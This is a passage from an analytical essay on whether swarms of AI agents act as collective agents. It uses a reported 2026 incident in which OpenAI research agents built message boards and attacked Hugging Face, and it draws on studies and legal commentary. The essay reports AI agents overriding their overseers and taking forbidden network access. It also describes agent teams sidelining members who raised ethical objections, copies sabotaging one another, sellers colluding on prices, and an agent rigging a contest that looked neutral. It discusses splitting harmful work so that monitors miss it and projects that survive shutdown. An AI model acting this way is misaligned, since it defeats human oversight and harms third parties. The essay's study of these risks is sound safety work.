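The investigators had six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. It gave them a nearly complete set of transcripts only for the last visit. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their writers and estimated that the agents in these transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, so the basic facts about who posted what are probably sound.

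The interpretation is less secure. Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the group was, which bears directly on the question of collective agency. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose. At least 7% of the transcripts contain small passages that the agents had falsified as tests. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal what caused its behaviour, so "We should obey collective" is weaker evidence than what the agent did next.

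Records of a single event also can't show what would have happened under other conditions, and the event would be hard to repeat because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to its own researchers. Others could try a harmless version with different models. If agents with solvable tasks still gave up their own chances of success to help the group, a shared problem would not be enough to explain the cooperation. Mixing models from several companies would show how much the cooperation depends on the agents being copies, and comparing models with and without teamwork training would test OpenAI's explanation. Experimenters could also remove the leading coordinator halfway through, leave the other agents running, and see whether the group carries on with the same plan.

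## How do the dangers change when the collective has aims of its own?

The July agents may have been too loosely connected to count as one agent, but a later swarm might be connected closely enough. Testing its members one at a time could then miss the swarm's aims. It could also give false reassurance, because a group can lack a safety property that all its members have.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that used its model, Claude. According to Anderson, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude split the work into tasks that looked harmless and had other copies of Claude carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the tasks' combined purpose. The hackers supplied the aim, but a swarm with harmful aims of its own could divide its work the same way.

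### Corrigible members and incorrigible groups

Corrigibility can also disappear when agents work side by side. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show this by extending an earlier model with one agent and one person. The agent can act at once, wait for the person's approval or switch itself off. Acting brings an unknown payoff *u*, and switching off brings 0. If the agent waits, the person sees the true payoff and approves with probability

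*e*^(*u*/β) / (*e*^(*u*/β) + 1),

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. The agent's belief about *u* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent prefers to wait, and so counts as corrigible, whenever

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

An unsure agent waits because the person knows more than it does. A confident agent doesn't, because the person might make a mistake.

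In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one marketing manager oversees both. If an agent acts, it launches its campaign and the manager can't stop it. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them and the payoff is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects a payoff of 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit for corrigibility is 0.5. Since 0.48 is below that limit, each agent would wait for the manager if the other campaign were off.

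The table shows what the agents expect from each combination of choices, with agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Both agents expect to do better if both wait than if both act. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by acting, and agent 2 then does better by acting too. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to override the manager. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

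The result depends on how the payoffs combine. If they are added together, agent 1 contributes *u*₁ whatever agent 2 does, so agents that would wait alone also wait together. In the advertising example, however, agent 1 contributes 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂) when the other campaign runs. This has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The variance puts the limit at 0.16, and the mean is above it, so agent 1 acts. Even a small departure from addition can change an agent's decision. If running both campaigns brought a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would contribute 0.55 and stop waiting.

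The model assumes that the agents have fixed beliefs, choose at the same moment and can't communicate. It also requires a manager who makes mistakes, since waiting would always be at least as good as acting if the manager reliably picked the best option. Communication would help in some cases. In an example from an earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues, two countries' AI systems face a cyberattack. Each gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, and a system that acts while the other waits gets 4. If the systems could talk, they might agree to wait, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. In the advertising example, agent 1 would gain by breaking such an agreement, so a promise wouldn't be enough, although sharing evidence might bring the agents' beliefs closer together.

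Formal results like this are sensitive to their assumptions even for one agent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines a related model, in which an agent learns what a person wants by interacting with them, and finds that the agent can stop being corrigible if the game repeats, the person is irrational or obtaining feedback reduces the payoff. We therefore can't infer much about real systems from the exact limits in the advertising example. More generally, an agent's willingness to wait can depend on what it expects other agents to do, so testing it alone can't establish whether it will wait. The two agents in the example can also end up overriding the manager without a joint aim. They receive the same payoff and disagree only about what it will be.

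### Organisations of AI agents

Experiments with language models have found a similar loss of restraint. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same twelve tasks to a single model and to a team of agents running that model. In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these ten on real cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

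In one consulting task, a bank wanted more profit from its loans and noted that its best customers were often poor or from minorities and paid a lot in late fees. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to help target these people and proposed fairer products. Its proposal scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. This proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

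In the consulting tasks, another model scores ethics by judging how well a proposal fits the constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude. In the software tasks, a better ethics score means recommending less misinformation or missing fewer cases of sepsis. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Claude Opus 4.1 | Gap with Claude Opus 4.5 |
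|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the gap between single agents and teams in the Opus 4.1 experiments. People who rated 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing where they came from also scored the teams much lower, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for single agents.

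Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how the teams divided their work. An agent that only had to project revenue or search the web rarely considered whether the whole plan was acceptable. When some agents objected, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. In a news task, one agent asked another to approve its plan to maximise misinformation. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

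The newer Opus model nearly closed the gap on two kinds of task, so the problem isn't inevitable. On the news task, it made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap didn't narrow. The results also vary between developers. Claude Sonnet 4 had large gaps, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mostly had none, but only because its single agents scored badly too. Teams running GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. All five models came out in 2025, and the tasks cover only two kinds of work.

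The client set the goals in these experiments, so the teams weren't pursuing aims of their own. But the way they treated objectors would matter a lot in a group that had its own aims. Adding well-behaved members to such a group might do little good if the others can work around them.

### Projects that outlive their members

A group's aim can also survive the loss of any one member. Suppose each agent in a single chain has a 90% chance of passing its project on to a successor. The project then has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten handovers.

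Now suppose that five agents, each as unreliable as before, carry the project in each generation, and that any one of them can restart it with all five successors. The project ends only if all five fail in the same generation. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the project survives ten handovers about 99.99% of the time.

Copies of one model don't fail independently, because a new safety filter or a change to the model's instructions might stop all five at once. In the table, each agent's chance of failure stays at 10% per handover, but the portion of that chance due to causes that stop every agent together varies.

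| Carriers in each generation | Chance that a shared cause stops all of them | Project survives ten handovers |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 35% |
| Five | 0% | 99.99% |
| Five | 1% | 90% |
| Five | 5% | 60% |
| Five | 10% | 35% |

If all failures have shared causes, a project carried by five agents is no safer than a project carried by one. This gives operators an advantage over a swarm of copies, because deleting one file or changing one instruction might end a project that would survive the loss of any single agent. But operators would first have to notice the project and find every place where the agents had stored it.

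Copies can also restart a project that nobody passed on to them, as the July agents may have done with their message board. If the same model tends to have the same idea in the same situation, removing every carrier won't prevent the project from restarting. Operators would also have to change the situation or the model.

### When copies turn together

Copies of a model can also be dangerous because they are similar, even without a plan or any communication between them. Researchers have often worried about an AI system that secretly keeps one bad goal wherever it works. Anderson argues that goals which appear only in certain situations can be dangerous too, because copies that face the same situation are likely to change in the same way. He calls this a sudden turn.

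Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of how similarly copies can behave. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and they all tried to get ahead by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

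These mistakes were harmless, but the same pattern with a bad goal would be hard to contain. Suppose each of a thousand agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning harmful in a given week. If they turn independently, about one does so in a typical week, and the chance that ten or more do so in the same week is roughly one in nine million. If they always turn together, each week carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that all of them turn harmful, and otherwise none do. An operator who has seen only weeks without harm can't easily tell either case from a safe system. In the second case, the agents assigned to catch the problem may also have turned harmful.

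Anderson describes two ways a sudden turn could happen. Agents could pass a harmful idea to one another, or many agents could come across the same trigger in a place they all use, such as a company's shared code. He notes that one recent study found the spread of harmful ideas between agents easy to reduce for now. He thinks developers should use a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family. That would help with sudden turns, since a trigger that affects one family might not affect another.

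Correlated agents still differ from a collective agent. A thousand copies that turn at the same moment could get in one another's way, as the agents sharing the job queue did. But they would all have a similar goal at the same time, which would help them become a collective agent if they then began to communicate.

### Do rogue swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson goes further and argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. On this account, agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others because they need more computing power, skills or access, while agents with modest goals can often succeed alone. Anderson expects that as models improve, the agents that still can't reach their goals alone will mostly be those with ambitious ones.

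A swarm's goals might drift. If members occasionally pick up new goals, those with the most ambitious goals have the strongest reason to win over the rest. Selection could push in the same direction, because each time developers shut down the swarms they can find, the survivors will tend to be better at hiding and more persistent.

He says the July incident gives mixed evidence for this. Agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, as the argument about formation predicts, but their goal was modest and stayed that way. Anderson counts the return of the message board as a sign of persistence, but it is weak evidence for selection if the second board came from a new group rather than the original one.

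The step from persistence to ambition is also doubtful. A swarm that wanted only a little unused computing time might survive because nobody noticed it, while one that tried to acquire a lot would be noticed. Ambitious goals could also make recruitment harder if they conflict with what the recruits already want. Anderson acknowledges that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones after accounting for how hard agents try to spread them. The argument about formation is the most convincing part, because it assumes only that agents look for help when they can't succeed alone.

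### Groups that fall apart

A swarm can pursue ambitious aims only if its agents keep cooperating, and they often fail to. In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Over four hours, the agents came to treat one another as saboteurs and retaliated. They locked one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

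How the fights ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. Some of the more capable agents locked out their rivals before making peace.

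Groups also often failed to use what their members knew. Anthropic gave each of four agents some of the facts needed for a decision, and the facts that all four had pointed to the wrong answer. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running the other models 17–36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. When swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, the results were bad whether or not one agent acted as chief executive.

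A swarm that can't build a playable game is unlikely to manage a long campaign against people trying to stop it, but this limit may not last. Mythos 5 was far better than older models at making peace and sharing facts, and agents cooperated without practice when it was profitable. In a pricing game, three to eight competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

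A truce can also lead agents to replace their users' instructions with a decision of their own. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a contest to see which language performed best. In its private reasoning, one agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language. Ending the sabotage was clearly good, but the losers had accepted the result and given up on their original instructions. This is a small example of a group making a binding choice, which the July agents as a whole never managed.

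### Automated corporations and AI services

A company run by AI could have such procedures from the start. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, suggests that AI systems with human-level abilities could form fully automated corporations. Citing List and Pettit, it says such a corporation might be a group agent whose beliefs and goals differ from those of its members.

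They also explain why it might be more unified than a human firm. A human chief executive can't talk to ten thousand employees, so large firms need layers of managers, and information gets lost between them. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to everyone, and the employees might even be copies of it. Genewein and colleagues list as open questions how to steer groups of AI systems and how to manage groups in which AI members are much faster and better informed than human ones.

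In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose creating something similar deliberately. They want the law to recognise companies that identifiable people own but AI systems run. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, which the company would need to sign contracts or spend money. The manager could share some of its powers with other AI systems, but it would have good reason to choose only systems with the same goals, because others might waste or steal the company's money and computing power. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money and computing power, and eventually the surviving companies would each behave like an agent with stable goals.

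Arbel and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a company with stable goals and money to lose will respond to the threat of a fine. That is plausible for ordinary harms, as long as courts can find out what happened and collect more than the company gained. But the process that stabilizes the company's goals also removes members who disagree with those goals, so if the goals turn out to be bad, fewer members will have a reason to resist.

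In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) objects that researchers usually imagine advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent. He instead expects a growing collection of AI services, each performing some kind of task. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services. In a talk published by Effective Altruism under the same title, he says that agents are products of such a system, not its centre. A translation service and a chip-design service, for example, don't need a common goal.

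On this picture, the main danger is what people ask the services to do. But nothing guarantees that the services will stay separate. Genewein and colleagues, citing Drexler's work, say that group agents might emerge from markets in AI services. The July agents were meant to work separately, much like services, but they still found one another. Services that keep no memory between tasks and can't choose whom they talk to would find it harder to form a group, but businesses will often want agents that remember and collaborate.

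### What human members can prevent

Companies and governments are already group agents of a sort, and some of their aims are harmful. One limit on them is that they need people to carry out their plans. An employee can refuse, tell a regulator or a journalist, or vote against the plan as a director, shareholder or union member. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that "power must check power", so institutions made up of people and AI agents will need similar conflict built into them.

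The number of people involved matters as much as their honesty. Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 88%. If 20 copies of one model replace them and all make the same choice, that chance falls to 10%, even though each copy is as likely to object as each person was. Independence among an institution's members therefore makes a bad plan harder to carry out, although independence also makes a rogue project harder to shut down.

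An organisation can also get past an objection more easily when it comes from an AI agent. A company that loses an engineer over a matter of conscience has to find and train a replacement, and the engineer may tell others what happened. An operator can restart an agent that refuses, reword the request and try again within seconds. The teams studied by Shen and colleagues didn't need an operator to get past objections, because the other agents left the objectors out. In the July incident a few agents refused to take part, but none of them told a person.

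People can also report what happens between organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that failures can arise between agents of different organisations, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. An employee who sees two companies' pricing systems settle on the same high price can report it to the competition authority, but no one can do this if the exchanges between the systems go unread.

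Human votes might remain a check for longer than the others. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, and the companies that Arbel and colleagues propose would still have human owners. But a director who depends on the company's AI for information may not know what to vote against. This is one of the worries behind gradual disempowerment.

Human members are an unreliable safeguard. Every consulting task in the experiments by Shen and colleagues came from a case in which regulators had accused a human organisation of wrongdoing, and many employees must have gone along with it. A well-trained model might refuse more consistently than they did, as the single agent in the bank example suggests. Developers could preserve more of the check that members' refusals provide by using models from several companies in one organisation, and by giving every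 agent a way to contact a person outside the group without the other agents being able to block it.

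## What does it cost to mistake a collective for one agent, or for many?

The right remedy depends on whether a group acts as one agent or as many, and people can mistake either for the other. Using models from several companies in one organisation makes sense if its members might otherwise act too much like one agent. It would do little about a race between rival firms, which already have different owners and plans.

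### Treating many agents as one

Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1,000 each. It has lent out most of the money and could raise only $60,000 if it had to sell its loans quickly. If all the depositors leave their money in, they will all eventually get it back. If they all try to withdraw it today, the first 60 in the queue will get their money and the other 40 will get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw too, even if the bank was sound before the run.

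From outside, this can look like an organised attack. Someone who sees it that way will look for whoever is behind it, and may find the person who started the rumour. But if that person were jailed, everyone in the queue would still have the same reason to stay. Treating the depositors as one agent also leads to bad predictions, because a single owner of all 100 accounts would never start a run that cost them $40,000.

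Deposit insurance works better, because insured depositors don't need to withdraw their money before others do. About 9,000 American banks failed in the four years before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Insurance wasn't the only reason for the drop, since many of the weakest banks had already closed.

People who treat a group as one agent also tend to look for its leader. Grinbaum warns that PHASEONE[big], the most visible coordinator in July, is an obvious candidate for blame even though it didn't lead the attack on Hugging Face. He compares it to Shemihazah, chief of the rebel angels in the story of Mount Hermon, who fears that he alone will be punished for what they all do. Deleting PHASEONE[big] would have left the other coordinators in place, along with thousands of agents stuck on the same impossible tasks. Removing those tasks,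 or telling the agents how the scorer really worked, might have helped more.

### Treating one agent as many

In the 1950s, General Electric, Westinghouse and other American makers of electrical equipment secretly agreed on who would win which contracts. For some sealed bids, they took turns on a schedule based on the phases of the moon. The pattern was visible only when all the firms' bids were compared, because each firm won some contracts and lost others, as any competitor does.

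General Electric made its managers sign a written policy against price-fixing, but its price-fixing with other firms continued as managers came and went. It ended after federal prosecutors brought cases that named the firms and their managers together. The firms had been setting prices much like a single seller, and correcting individual managers hadn't stopped them.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the warnings OpenAI received before and after the attack on Hugging Face.

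| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Shut nothing down |
| June 27 | Something was scanning the research network | Traced this to a test that used an internal service as a message board, and advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Someone had taken administrator control of that service | Made partial fixes and resumed the tests on July 7 |
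| July 19–20 | Its own models had attacked Hugging Face | Shut down the research models on July 23 |
| July 29 | One version of a model was still active | Found it 64 days after the first warning |

The early responses might have been adequate for separate faults, but they did not address the agents' habit of building places to talk. That habit kept returning, whether or not the agents of May and July belonged to one group. Nguyen and colleagues instead see ordinary failures of management, and think that talk of rogue agents distracts from them. The two readings are compatible, because managers who had asked what the agents were doing together would have had a stronger reason to stop the tests.

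An operator needn't be sure that a group is one agent before treating it as one. Suppose restarting a misbehaving agent causes a loss of 1, and stopping the whole group and erasing its shared files causes a loss of 10. Restarting one agent is enough if the agents are separate, but a joint project that survives the restart will cause a further loss of 100. If the probability of such a project is *p*, restarting one agent has an expected loss of 1 + 100*p*, so stopping the group is better whenever *p* is above 9%. These numbers are invented, and the operator would need to be more confident if the project were less harmful.

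### Do we need a theory for this?

Around the start of 2025, Jonas Hallgren commented on Steven Byrnes's *My AGI safety research*, a review of the previous year's work. He asked what Byrnes thought about multipolar threats, Levin's work on morphogenesis, and extending theories of agency to groups, and when people should stretch or restrain these concepts. Hallgren studies how groups of people and AI systems can coordinate, and tries to connect frameworks from different fields instead of reducing everything to one.

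Byrnes answered without giving reasons. He enjoyed biology but hadn't found Levin's work useful for his own. He had no grand framework for groups and thought nobody needed one. Instead he relied on a long list of ordinary ideas, such as incentives, races to the bottom, coordination problems, social norms, bureaucracy and selection effects. He thought people should keep clarifying these ideas and adding to them, but acknowledged that he might not know what he was missing.

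Byrnes's answer partly reflects his own research. He was trying to work out how the brain produces human social instincts, so that people who build brain-like AI will know what to reward. A theory of swarms would hardly help with that, but it could help someone who runs a thousand agents.

His broader claim is harder to dismiss. Deposit insurance doesn't require a theory of agency, and Critch and Christiano argued about the production web almost entirely in terms of competition and incentives. A reader once asked Kulveit whether a computer network, an ecosystem or an insect colony was an agent, and even he replied that he had no satisfactory general answer and usually fell back on Dennett's three stances.

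The best reply to Byrnes is that his ideas apply only once we know who the players are, because incentives always belong to somebody. Competition should push down General Electric's and Westinghouse's bids if they are two players, but not if they act as one seller. People usually know where one person stops and another begins. But ten copies of a model that share a memory and a score might be ten players or one, and we can't tell which from his list of ordinary ideas.

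Byrnes could answer that lawyers settle such questions without a theory of agency. In 1984, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that a company can't illegally conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary, since the two have the same interests. But the court could look up who owned the subsidiary, and there is no register of which AI agents have come to share a goal.

A theory of collective agency would be worth having if it led to better predictions than the ordinary ideas do. To test this, researchers could record 50 groups of AI agents at work and give the records to two teams of forecasters. Both teams would know the agents' instructions and incentives, but only one would also use a causal test for collective agency. Each team would predict what every group will do if experimenters remove its busiest coordinator or tell half of its members that the job is cancelled. If the team with the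 test did clearly better, on groups that nobody had used to develop it, the theory would add to what people already knew. If the teams did equally well, Byrnes would be right. Jørgensen and colleagues have applied their test only to simple models and simulated voters, so it is far from passing such a trial.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

A theory might also fail because there is no single fact for it to find. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of choices that the observer makes beforehand. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and argue that each depends on such a choice:

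- **It has a boundary.** When someone feels their way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- **It is the source of its own actions.** A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. In a causal model, the verdict can depend on which variables the modeller includes.
- **It has a goal.** As with Dennett's lectern, we can make up a goal to fit almost anything, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, so we have to choose which goals count.
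- **It adapts.** A program that follows a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, and we can choose whether to count that as adapting.

All four choices arise for the July agents. For example, we might count the message board's files as part of the group or treat them as a tool, and this choice affects whether the group seems to remember anything after its members stop.

Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain. If some frames predict better than others, the choice between them isn't arbitrary in the usual sense. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a way of choosing frames to later work.

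Hallgren builds on this idea in his essay "A Phylogeny of Agents". An economist may describe an ant colony as a market in which scent trails work like prices, a biologist may describe it as one organism, and a cognitive scientist may see a system that processes information. Hallgren suggests that each field developed its description to solve its own prediction problems. He proposes tracing how these descriptions are related, as biologists trace the descent of species, to learn which can safely be combined.

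Hallgren's main example is a firm run entirely by AI agents. To an economist, the firm looks aligned because it obeys the law, responds to prices and makes money for its shareholders. A decision theorist sees agents that pursue exactly the objectives they were given. But a researcher who studies cooperation may see a firm that feeds a dangerous race, and a biologist may see one so specialised that a shock could destroy it. He concludes that the same firm can be aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

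This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the economist and the cooperation researcher can agree on everything the firm does. The economist is asking whether it serves its shareholders, and the researcher is asking whether it harms everyone else. In the same way, we can say that a factory is profitable and pollutes a river without any puzzle about what kind of agent it is. When we call something "aligned", we need to say which system we mean and whose wishes it should follow. Hallgren's example is still a useful warning, since an auditor who checks only the agents' objectives could approve the firm and miss the race.

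A judgment can be relative to a purpose without being arbitrary. Someone walking down the aisle of a moving train is slow relative to the seats and fast relative to the ground, and both speeds are facts. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a mathematical account of agency, makes its claims relative to a chosen level of description and time span, and compares systems only when those choices match. It denies that agency is therefore an arbitrary effect of the observer.

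Among the July agents, a team that had an owner and kept its rules for a few hours could count as one agent for that time, while the whole board over five days might not. An operator should look at the team to stop the current attack, but at the board and the training to prevent the next one. The danger is that people will choose which group and time span to consider after they know which conclusion suits them. Companies, for instance, have a reason to prefer whichever description shifts blame away from them.

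### When can a group be held responsible?

Treating a swarm as one agent may be the best way to predict it, but that doesn't tell a court whom to punish. Fourie separates legal personhood, the status of holding rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change those rights and duties by acting. A newborn baby is a legal person but can't sign a contract. We can predict a good deal of what the baby does by supposing that it wants milk, but nobody holds it responsible for its behaviour. A shell company that owns one flat and does nothing all year gives us almost no behaviour to predict, but it can still owe taxes.

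Companies get this status from the law, which lets them own property, make contracts and go to court in their own names. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that they are also moral agents. In his account, a company's internal decision structure, which consists of its organisation chart and its rules for making decisions, turns what individuals do into something the company does. If five directors raise their hands to vote for closing a factory, for example, those individual acts are also the company's decision under its rules.

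French's condition resembles List and Pettit's. The July board as a whole fails it, but an automated corporation could easily pass.

The argument over blaming groups is older than French's work. After the Second World War, some commentators held the German people as a whole responsible for the atrocities. The philosopher H. D. Lewis objected in 1948 that only individuals act and answer for their actions, and that respect for individuals requires us to say so. A nation includes people who resisted and children who did nothing, so blaming it as one agent can be unjust as well as inaccurate. The philosopher Virginia Held later suggested that a group can be morally responsible if it has a procedure for making decisions, but a random collection of people can't.

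Fourie sorts agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. He considers three of the eight resulting combinations conventional, three contested and two controversial. He classes a company's legal agency as conventional and its moral agency as contested. Giving legal agency to a single AI system is controversial, but he thinks it may be worth considering where nobody can trace the system's behaviour to a particular human decision. Developers and owners would still keep their own responsibility.

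The typology shows why calling something an agent doesn't answer every question about its agency. But it doesn't provide a way to tell whether a thousand AI agents are one collective or a thousand individuals, so we still need separate tests for that. List also requires much more than predictability for responsibility, including the ability to make moral judgments. We can easily predict a fox's behavior by treating it as an agent, but we don't hold it responsible for eating chickens. We may instead hold responsible the person who left the gate open.

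### Who should answer for a swarm?

The agents in July belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state sued two OpenAI entities on November 16 and left room for 100 other defendants it may identify later. The state wants court orders, penalties and any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

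The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects stories about rogue AI and blames a company culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Like the dispute over the swarm, this one is about whether to focus on one member or the whole group, here one company or the industry. Both sides could be partly right. Competition between labs may make careless testing more likely, and penalties for one careless lab would give the others a reason to be careful.

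Nguyen and colleagues go further than Bonta and deny that the models have any agency of their own. They don't need this claim to hold OpenAI responsible, because a dog's owner can be liable for a bite even though the dog chose to bite.

Under current law, describing AI systems as agents doesn't automatically make their owners liable. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that an employer is liable when an employee breaks into another firm's computers while doing the job, even if the employer was careful. AI systems aren't employees or legal persons, so this rule doesn't cover them, and a victim would generally have to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, law professor Ryan Calo says a criminal case would probably fail because it would require proof of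 at least recklessness. He adds that future defendants will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

If the law did treat AI systems like employees, a developer could escape liability for a swarm that pursued its own aims. Weil compares two nightclub bouncers. The club is liable for one who breaks a customer's arm while guarding the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The July agents resemble the first bouncer because they were trying to get a high score on OpenAI's test. If a later swarm pursued a goal of its own, its developer could argue that the swarm resembled the second. A finding of collective agency would then reduce the developer's liability in the cases that worry safety researchers most.

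Weil prefers a rule like the one for keepers of wild animals, who must pay for the harm their animals do even if the keepers were careful. A court using this rule wouldn't have to decide whether the swarm was one agent or what it wanted. The rule would also make developers pay for harm when they had taken every reasonable precaution, which might discourage some useful safety tests.

Any rule of this kind requires the agent to have an owner. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays its costs from a digital wallet that nobody else controls. Lopez knows of no documented case. New systems for naming agents could help investigators trace an agent to whoever launched it, much as internet addresses help identify who runs a website, but an agent evading detection would have no reason to register.

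When many agents are involved, tracing causes may not lead to one person either. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a chain of responsibility among many AI agents may have no unique end. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a related result by Braham and van Hees about group decisions like those in the discursive dilemma. If every outcome of a procedure has at least one responsible member, and responsibility is never fragmented, then one member must be a dictator. So a group that shares power can't count on finding one culprit afterwards. It is safer to decide in advance who will answer for the group, as the law does when it makes an owner or operator liable.

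### Matching remedies to groups

Some remedies work whether a group is described as one agent or as many. After the attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on its agents and faster intervention. Isolation, for instance, stops separate agents from copying one another's bad ideas and makes it harder for them to form a group with aims of its own. Other remedies fit only one description, and the table gives examples for four kinds of group.

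| Group | If its members act separately | If it acts as one agent | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Change everyone's incentives with taxes, insurance or safety rules | Look for a cartel and break it up | Each trader or firm, for its own conduct |
| Firm | Change pay and targets, and protect employees who report wrongdoing | Fine the firm, or make it change how it reaches decisions | The firm, and managers for their own part |
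| State | Negotiate with ministries separately, and penalise particular officials | Use treaties, deterrence or sanctions | The state, and leaders for their own part |
| AI swarm | Remove impossible tasks, correct false beliefs, and retrain or restart single agents | Test the group as a whole, stop its members together, and clear their shared files | The developer or operator, named in advance |
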